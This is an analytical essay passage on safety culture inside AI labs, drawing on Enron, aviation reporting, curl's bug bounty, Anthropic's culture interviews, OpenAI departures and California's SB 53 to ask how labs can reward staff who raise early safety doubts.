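The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts and inflating its profits. The fraud endangered no one's physical safety, but the company combined ambitious talk about values with a harsh system for rating staff. John Bingham, who has studied unethical behaviour meant to benefit the company, calls Enron "a classic example of a high-functioning, high-mission, strong-values organization" in BYU News' *Why employees do bad things*.

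Enron's stated values were respect, integrity, communication and excellence. Twice a year, committees of managers ranked employees from 1 to 5 and had to place roughly 15% of them in the bottom group, where they had to improve quickly or leave. The ratings officially reflected the company's values, but the accounting professor C. William Thomas wrote in *The Rise and Fall of Enron* (2002) that employees came to believe that only the profits they produced really counted.

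In *Charismatic Leadership and Corporate Cultism at Enron* (2005), Dennis Tourish and Naheed Vatcha compared the company to a cult, with admired leaders, a grand vision, intense recruitment and little tolerance of doubt. In their account, the ranking system helped eliminate dissent. Everyone knew that a bad review could end a career, and that the reviewers believed in the company's success or were profiting from it. Employees with doubts therefore had good reason to display enthusiasm instead.

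According to Bethany McLean and Peter Elkind's history of Enron, *The Smartest Guys in the Room* (2003), staff who assessed the risks of deals could receive bad performance reviews from the people whose deals they questioned. An AI lab would recreate this arrangement if it asked product managers for feedback on the evaluators who hold up their launches. Many companies would consider asking for such feedback ordinary good practice.

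Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001 that the company might collapse in a wave of accounting scandals. Her first letter was anonymous. After she came forward, management asked the company's lawyers about the risks of dismissing her. She kept her job, but Enron went bankrupt a few months later.

Tourish and Vatcha worked largely from accounts that others published after Enron's collapse, when former employees had strong reason to describe themselves as trapped. Their analysis can't separate the effect of the rankings from those of the large bonuses, the rising share price or the fraud. Many companies have ranked their staff harshly without committing accounting fraud. Enron's managers also mostly ignored the official values and paid staff for profit, unlike a lab that overvalues professed commitment. But employees in both would learn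 that citing the official values doesn't protect anyone who criticises the company.

### Paying for the report instead

A lab could reward people for reporting problems, regardless of what they believe. Based on Burris's results, the Institute for PR similarly recommends rewarding both employees who make suggestions and managers who act on them. Managers need an incentive as much as their subordinates do, because a manager who delays a launch over a subordinate's warning bears most of the burden.

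Some experimental evidence supports paying for reports. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could report wrongdoing that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Money made them considerably more likely to report. It didn't substantially weaken the motivation that came from expecting others' approval or disapproval, although such crowding out is common in the models. But the participants knew they were looking at wrongdoing, while the engineer with the odd test runs doesn't know whether she has found a danger or a quirk in the software.

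American aviation offers people who report safety problems protection instead of money. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes the names, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. People have sent in more than two million reports. This is good evidence that protection gets people to report, but it doesn't show that the reports made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. An AI lab could easily copy the main features, including the outside body that receives the reports, but it would be harder to keep a reporter anonymous if only four people ran the test.

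People game rewards for reports, as a recent case in software security shows. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, began paying outsiders to find security flaws in 2019. The programme worked well for years and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then people began to send in large numbers of plausible but worthless reports, many written with AI. In January 2026 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end. He said that fewer than one report in twenty was now real and that checking them was exhausting a small team.

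A lab has some advantages over curl. It knows its reporters, who would lose their colleagues' respect if they submitted worthless reports, and it can have someone outside their team judge the quality. But staff with access to strong AI models could produce a convincing report on almost anything in minutes, so paying by the number of reports would soon cause problems.

Paying only for confirmed faults, the obvious defence, would repeat a version of NASA's mistake. Rocha couldn't have shown that the wing was damaged without the pictures, so such a bounty would have offered him nothing when he needed encouragement. A lab could instead give staff credit for well-reasoned questions that it then spends money on answering, whatever the answers. Some questions would uncover no fault, and the lab would have to accept that expense and make sure that nobody's next appraisal suffered for it.

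## Evidence from inside AI labs

No leading AI lab seems to have announced that it gives staff credit for asking awkward questions. In February 2020, after three days at OpenAI's office, the journalist Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* that the company tied employees' pay to something much less specific, how well they adhered to its charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quoted Hao's description of the charter as "so sacred" that it affected pay. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer at the time, recited it "like scripture".

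OpenAI's 2018 charter makes at least one definite promise. The company said it would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, and would help that project instead. It defined AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. But it also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An engineer who delayed a model to run more tests and one who worked all weekend to finish it could both claim to be following the charter. Whoever set their pay had to decide which of them was following it better, much as factory bosses in Walder's account decided what counted as devotion to the cause.

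Hao's report is nearly seven years old, and OpenAI had a small fraction of its current staff then. There seems to be no public information on how much money depended on adherence to the charter, how managers judged adherence, or whether the rule still exists. The report is good evidence that a leading lab was willing to reward commitment through pay, but it doesn't show how the reward affected staff.

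Even less is public about promotion. Anthropic lists "Put the mission first" among its values, but doesn't appear to have published whether those values count in promotions. In 2022 Google, DeepMind's parent company, introduced a review system that rates employees' impact from "not enough" to "transformative". A safety researcher could presumably earn a high rating with an important finding, but neither Google nor DeepMind seems to have explained how commitment to safety affects promotion at DeepMind. Any of the three labs could be using a values-based appraisal like the one at Barclays, and outsiders might not know.

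Anthropic's culture interview is the practice outsiders know most about. It screens job applicants, so evidence about it mainly concerns who gets into the lab rather than who gets promoted.

### What the culture interview can find out

According to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero as a result. Others remembered milder questions about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they faced and how they handled it.

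Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company has held culture interviews since its first day. Two former employees told Axios that the share-price question is newer, and posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest interviewers were asking it by 2025.

The share-price question is a weak test of belief because candidates don't own shares in the company yet, so they lose nothing by saying they would give them up. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy, because they wanted to do good while also building a sustainable business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". But the candidate had told someone with power over their career something unwelcome, which is roughly what a lab needs its evaluation staff to do. If interviewers mark people down for such answers, they select against candour, though a single anonymous post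 doesn't prove that Anthropic's interviewers do this.

The question about a moral quandary is better because it is about something the candidate has done. Interviewers could improve it by asking about a time when the candidate gave a boss an unwelcome warning, and then speaking to a former colleague who was there.

Some candidates also spend thousands of dollars on private coaches or on practice interviews with engineers at leading AI firms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells this kind of preparation, said that spending a few thousand dollars could raise someone's salary by $200,000. The coaching is for interviews in general, and much of it is presumably technical. But if $5,000 of practice also teaches an unbeliever to talk convincingly about AI risk, faking belief costs a fortieth of the first year's $200,000 gain. In the earlier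 signalling examples, a test of belief worked only if faking cost more than the prize was worth.

Anthropic makes a standard offer and doesn't negotiate, so a candidate can't get a bigger salary by giving a more moving answer. This limits the damage from rewarding professed commitment.

One of Axios' anonymous sources said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If the source is right, Amodei has doubts about people who passed the screen. If new employees hear about his doubts, the sincere ones could have as much reason as the rest to show more devotion than they feel.

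### Vendrov's doubts

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of working among people hired this way. Vendrov held a junior role at Anthropic from late 2022 to May 2023, and about forty people worked in the office when he started.

Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, unsure whether the job offer depended on his answer.

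Giving away two-thirds of one's shares is a real sacrifice, unlike an interview answer, and at Anthropic it could be an enormous one. But the pledge was hard to interpret because the question came up during recruitment. The recruiter may have meant it as entirely optional, but a candidate who wants the job and suspects that it comes with a pledge may treat the remaining third as the offer. Anthropic could have avoided this ambiguity, and learned more about its staff, by asking them some months after they started and not telling their managers their answers.

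Vendrov also describes a lunch at which someone said that everyone was there because of x-risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity. His teammate disagreed, saying that some of them thought the technology was cool and wanted to build cool things. There was an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded, and the conversation moved on. The pause was a very mild penalty, and the teammate was evidently willing to risk it. Still, informal standing works through such reactions, and everyone at the table learned from this one which answer passes without comment.

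By November, Vendrov had lost much of his motivation. He had expected to help decide how the company would put its models to beneficial use, but others had mostly decided already, and the company was automating customer support to raise money for larger models. He also doubted that its main approach to alignment, training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, would keep working as models grew. He describes the leadership as "very responsive to criticism". Yet he suppressed his doubts, partly because his colleagues were brilliant and partly because he distrusted his own fondness for grand theories. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. Because he couldn't win any of his arguments, he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better ones.

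Vendrov deferred to people he thought were cleverer. Most of the theories in earlier sections explain silence by fear or self-interest, but neither seems to have been his main reason. Responsive leaders can make such deference more likely, because someone who hears a good reply to every objection may decide that the objections were mistaken. But a doubt can be correct even if the person who has it argues badly. A lab could deal with this by keeping a written list of unresolved doubts about its plans and letting people add to it without defending their entries.

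Vendrov's doubts were mostly about strategy, so his account is weaker evidence about what happens when someone raises a specific warning. He also complained that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, and his manager told him to work more hours so that he could do both those and the work the company needed. The manager was treating belief as a source of free labour, which resembles the overwork Kunda saw at Tech.

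Senior staff applied the professed values to themselves. After the company surprised employees with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone, because they weren't there to get rich, and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Employees could take the message as sincere or as a hint about how to behave, and it was probably both.

Vendrov acknowledges that he took few notes, gives only the gist of what people said, and remembers emotional moments best. He also left out whatever he thought would breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. A long relationship had just ended when he joined, and he was still somewhat burned out from his own start-up, so some of his unhappiness may have had little to do with Anthropic. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) writes that the "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at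 the company is now everywhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. If he is right, one lab's hiring can't be the main cause.

### Shared beliefs in a much larger company

By November 2026, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Even if all of Vendrov's forty or so colleagues had stayed, they would have made up less than 1% of the staff. A company that grows this fast has to rely on hiring, talks, memos and peers to pass on its beliefs.

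Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). He gives regular talks, which staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", and tries to avoid "corpo speak" in them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). A chief executive who speaks plainly about problems makes it easier for others to mention them. But the engineers Kunda studied also heard a great deal of informal talk from their leaders, and a leader's candour does not necessarily mean that staff are candid in return.

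The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including current and former employees, for a report that Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. The reporters found that people inside the company treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Anthropic's model Claude might be conscious.

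The first two of these beliefs matter for safety culture because they give staff reasons to keep building. If superhuman AI is inevitable, refusing to build it achieves little, and if a rival state would otherwise get there first, refusing may look dangerous. An employee who left in 2026 described the reasoning to the Post: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". Someone who sincerely holds this view can care a great deal about catastrophe and still approve a doubtful release. The beliefs could also be true, in which case approving such a release might sometimes be right. But when nearly everyone at a lab shares an assumption, few people will check whether it still holds.

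In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo writes that Anthropic has perhaps the most ideologically devoted staff of any model developer, and that some researchers call it "cultish". She attributes this partly to its recruiting process. Her comparison with other labs is an impression, since nobody seems to have given the staff of several labs the same questionnaire. Anthropic's reputation also attracts mission-minded people, and would do so without a culture interview.

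Growth may since have weakened that devotion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. Nolan also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run a body that sets safety benchmarks, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to make AI labs compete on safety and remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

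Adler's remark is about what Anthropic builds and how fast, and it could be correct even if the company had the best safety culture in the industry. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, assesses safety culture separately. He credits the company with working to establish a relatively strong one but still considers it inadequate.

Five people are also a tiny sample of a workforce of more than 5,000. Reporters usually have to rely on whoever will talk, and people with a grievance are more willing than most. Readers can't judge the motives of anonymous sources. But some of the Post's sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, which is relevant to safety culture. As in the Boeing inquiry, that fear could keep people quiet even if it were mistaken.

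### People who objected

The clearest public cases of safety staff falling out with their lab come from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. That August, Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that nearly half of its staff working on long-term risks had left within several months.

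Leike still cared about the problem after he moved to Anthropic, but OpenAI lost a senior person who could have raised later objections. If Kokotajlo's estimate is about right, a survey of the remaining staff would have missed many of the company's most worried employees. We can't tell from the departures whether OpenAI's way of rewarding commitment contributed to them. Leike complained about priorities and resources, and he could have made the same complaint at a lab that never mentioned its mission.

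In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, the chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It dropped the terms from its exit papers and released former employees from their promises, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

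Anthropic had a smaller version of the problem. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

People who left a lab in 2022 or 2023 and didn't criticise it may have been content, or they may have been protecting shares that these agreements put at risk. Their silence is therefore very weak evidence that the lab had a good safety culture.

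Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew much more attention. Coxon had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and left because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. His announcement soon had more than 115 million views. Yet he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, and he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead.

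Coxon's interview is therefore mixed evidence. He is a critic with little reason to flatter Anthropic, so it counts in the company's favour that he reported no breach of its safety standards, though he had worked there for only four months. He also thought that colleagues sometimes used fear of rivals to justify their work. This matches the Post's reporting on shared beliefs, and unlike most of the Post's sources, he was named.

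In 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety and mission oversight bodies, they write that staff had been able to raise safety concerns, disagree openly and consult independent safety organisations. They worry that their abrupt dismissal, and what the company said about it, have made former colleagues afraid to do the same.

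The three say that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives and that they acted within the working norms of the time. They deny being the source of a leak to the news site The Information. Their letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. An employer can have good reasons to dismiss a sincere and capable safety researcher, for example over the handling of confidential information.

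Even if OpenAI had such a reason, its remaining staff would need to know what was allowed. A researcher who thinks that calling an outside expert might end her career will probably stop calling, whether or not the company would object. If the letter is accurate, strong commitment and a record of useful safety work did not protect these three from dismissal. The letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour, because people the company had just dismissed describe its earlier culture as open and say they were proud to be part of it.

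Staff at OpenAI have also won arguments with senior leadership. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one case, drawing on internal Slack messages. Few companies have junior staff with that much leverage. Highly paid researchers whom rivals would hire can argue at little risk to their careers, whatever their appraisals reward, so the episode may reflect the job market more than the safety culture.

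In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. That would be about a tenth of a staff of 4,000, or a smaller share if the company had grown beyond that.

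The letter shows that public concern about the pace of AI extends beyond the few people who resign. Large numbers also protect the signers, as in Kuran's model, because a company can't easily single out one name among several hundred. But the signers asked a government to act, and an employee can do that while thinking her own lab is the most careful in the world. Some of the 394 might be unwilling to tell their own manager that next week's release should wait, and some employees who didn't sign may have been ready to say so but disliked petitions.

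### Where a worried employee can go

Since 2024, the labs have written down more of what employees may do. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that covers employees' rights to make protected disclosures. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if a report concerned the executive in charge.

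California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned part of this into law in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can investigate it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly.

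Under the law, once an employee shows that her report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This makes a vague appraisal criterion somewhat less useful to a manager who wants revenge, because the company would have to show that "less aligned with the mission" described something other than the report.

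SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A product engineer who finds such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

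The engineer with the odd test runs works on evaluations, so the law probably covers her job. It may not cover her warning, because she doesn't yet know whether the runs mean anything. NASA's engineers were in much the same position when they asked for photographs. A cautious lawyer might tell her to find out more first. The law is most useful to someone who already has strong evidence, so the lab's own habits matter more when someone has only early doubts.

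Outside assessors might hear some of those doubts. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees. Assessors don't set bonuses, so an evaluator at the lab could tell one of them about three odd runs without worrying how it would look in her appraisal, though that depends largely on whether managers can find out who said what.

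OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee provides some evidence that bad news can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed. Its requests for more information had delayed releases at other times, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but noted the lack of detail about when and why the committee acted. It also saw warning signs about the independence of the company's oversight. It isn't clear from the testimony whether a junior employee's warning led to either formal request. If a lab published even a short account of one such case, it would give staff a better reason to speak up than adding another value to its careers page would.

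### Unobserved, at a cost, and after the reward

There is little public evidence of how lab employees behave when they think nobody is watching. The closest substitute is private writing that later becomes public. In a 2022 internal memo released in court records, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30%, according to the Post. Because he was writing for colleagues and not for customers or regulators, the memo is fairly good evidence that his public warnings are more than marketing. However, a founder who wants a committed staff also has a reason to impress colleagues.

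The Post's reporters also saw a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager described the culture interview to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The joke suggests some distance from the official language, but the engineers Kunda studied made similar jokes and still worked through their weekends. To learn what people do unobserved, a lab would have to look at their work, for example by checking how often evaluators investigate an odd result that no required test covers.

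There is more evidence about sacrifice, and nearly all of it is about money. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of about 4,000. That average is 34 times the typical level at other large technology companies before they went public. Employees with that much to lose may keep quiet to protect their shares, whatever appraisal system the lab uses. Equity is therefore a serious alternative explanation for silence that critics blame on a lab's culture.

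Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so it is hard to see how resigning would have benefited him as a shareholder. Kokotajlo expected to lose far more money than Coxon. Money wasn't either man's main motive.

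They did, however, gain esteem from people outside the labs who share their worries, and neither had to keep working with the same colleagues. People who stay and risk losing their colleagues' respect give better evidence of internalization, but they rarely appear in the press because their objections are confidential and often succeed or fail within a few days.

Staff who give their shares away are trying to solve a related problem. An Anthropic employee wrote that pledging half of their equity to charity was an easy decision. The employee had also seriously considered irrevocably committing all of it, so that the company would have at least one person whom shares visibly could not bias. Committing everything would be an expensive and fairly convincing signal, but it would not remove every pressure to agree. Vendrov, for example, suppressed his doubts largely out of deference to brilliant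 colleagues. Amodei has repeatedly pledged to donate 80% of his wealth, but he is on course to become so rich that the remaining 20% would be a fortune.

Companies make sacrifices too. Anthropic lost government contracts by refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. Axios points out that the refusal may not have cost it revenue overall, since its Claude app then reached the top of the US app store charts. A decision like this can still affect staff, because they have seen the company give up contracts over a principle. Guiso and colleagues found that what employees see their managers do is a better guide than the stated values.

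The evidence on whether commitment lasts after the reward ends comes from people who have left the labs. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, on the day the company's shares began trading. Korbak and colleagues kept pressing OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them. None of them could expect a promotion from their former employer for this, so their actions are about as good evidence of lasting commitment as anyone could give.

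Reporters hear mainly from former staff who still care about AI risk. Suppose that 100 people leave a lab in a year and five of them go on to campaign about AI risk. The other 95 may include some who work quietly on safety elsewhere and some who stopped thinking about it once their appraisals no longer depended on it, and neither group writes open letters. To find out how large each group is, someone would have to contact all 100 and ask what they work on now and which concerns they would have raised if doing so had not put their shares at risk.
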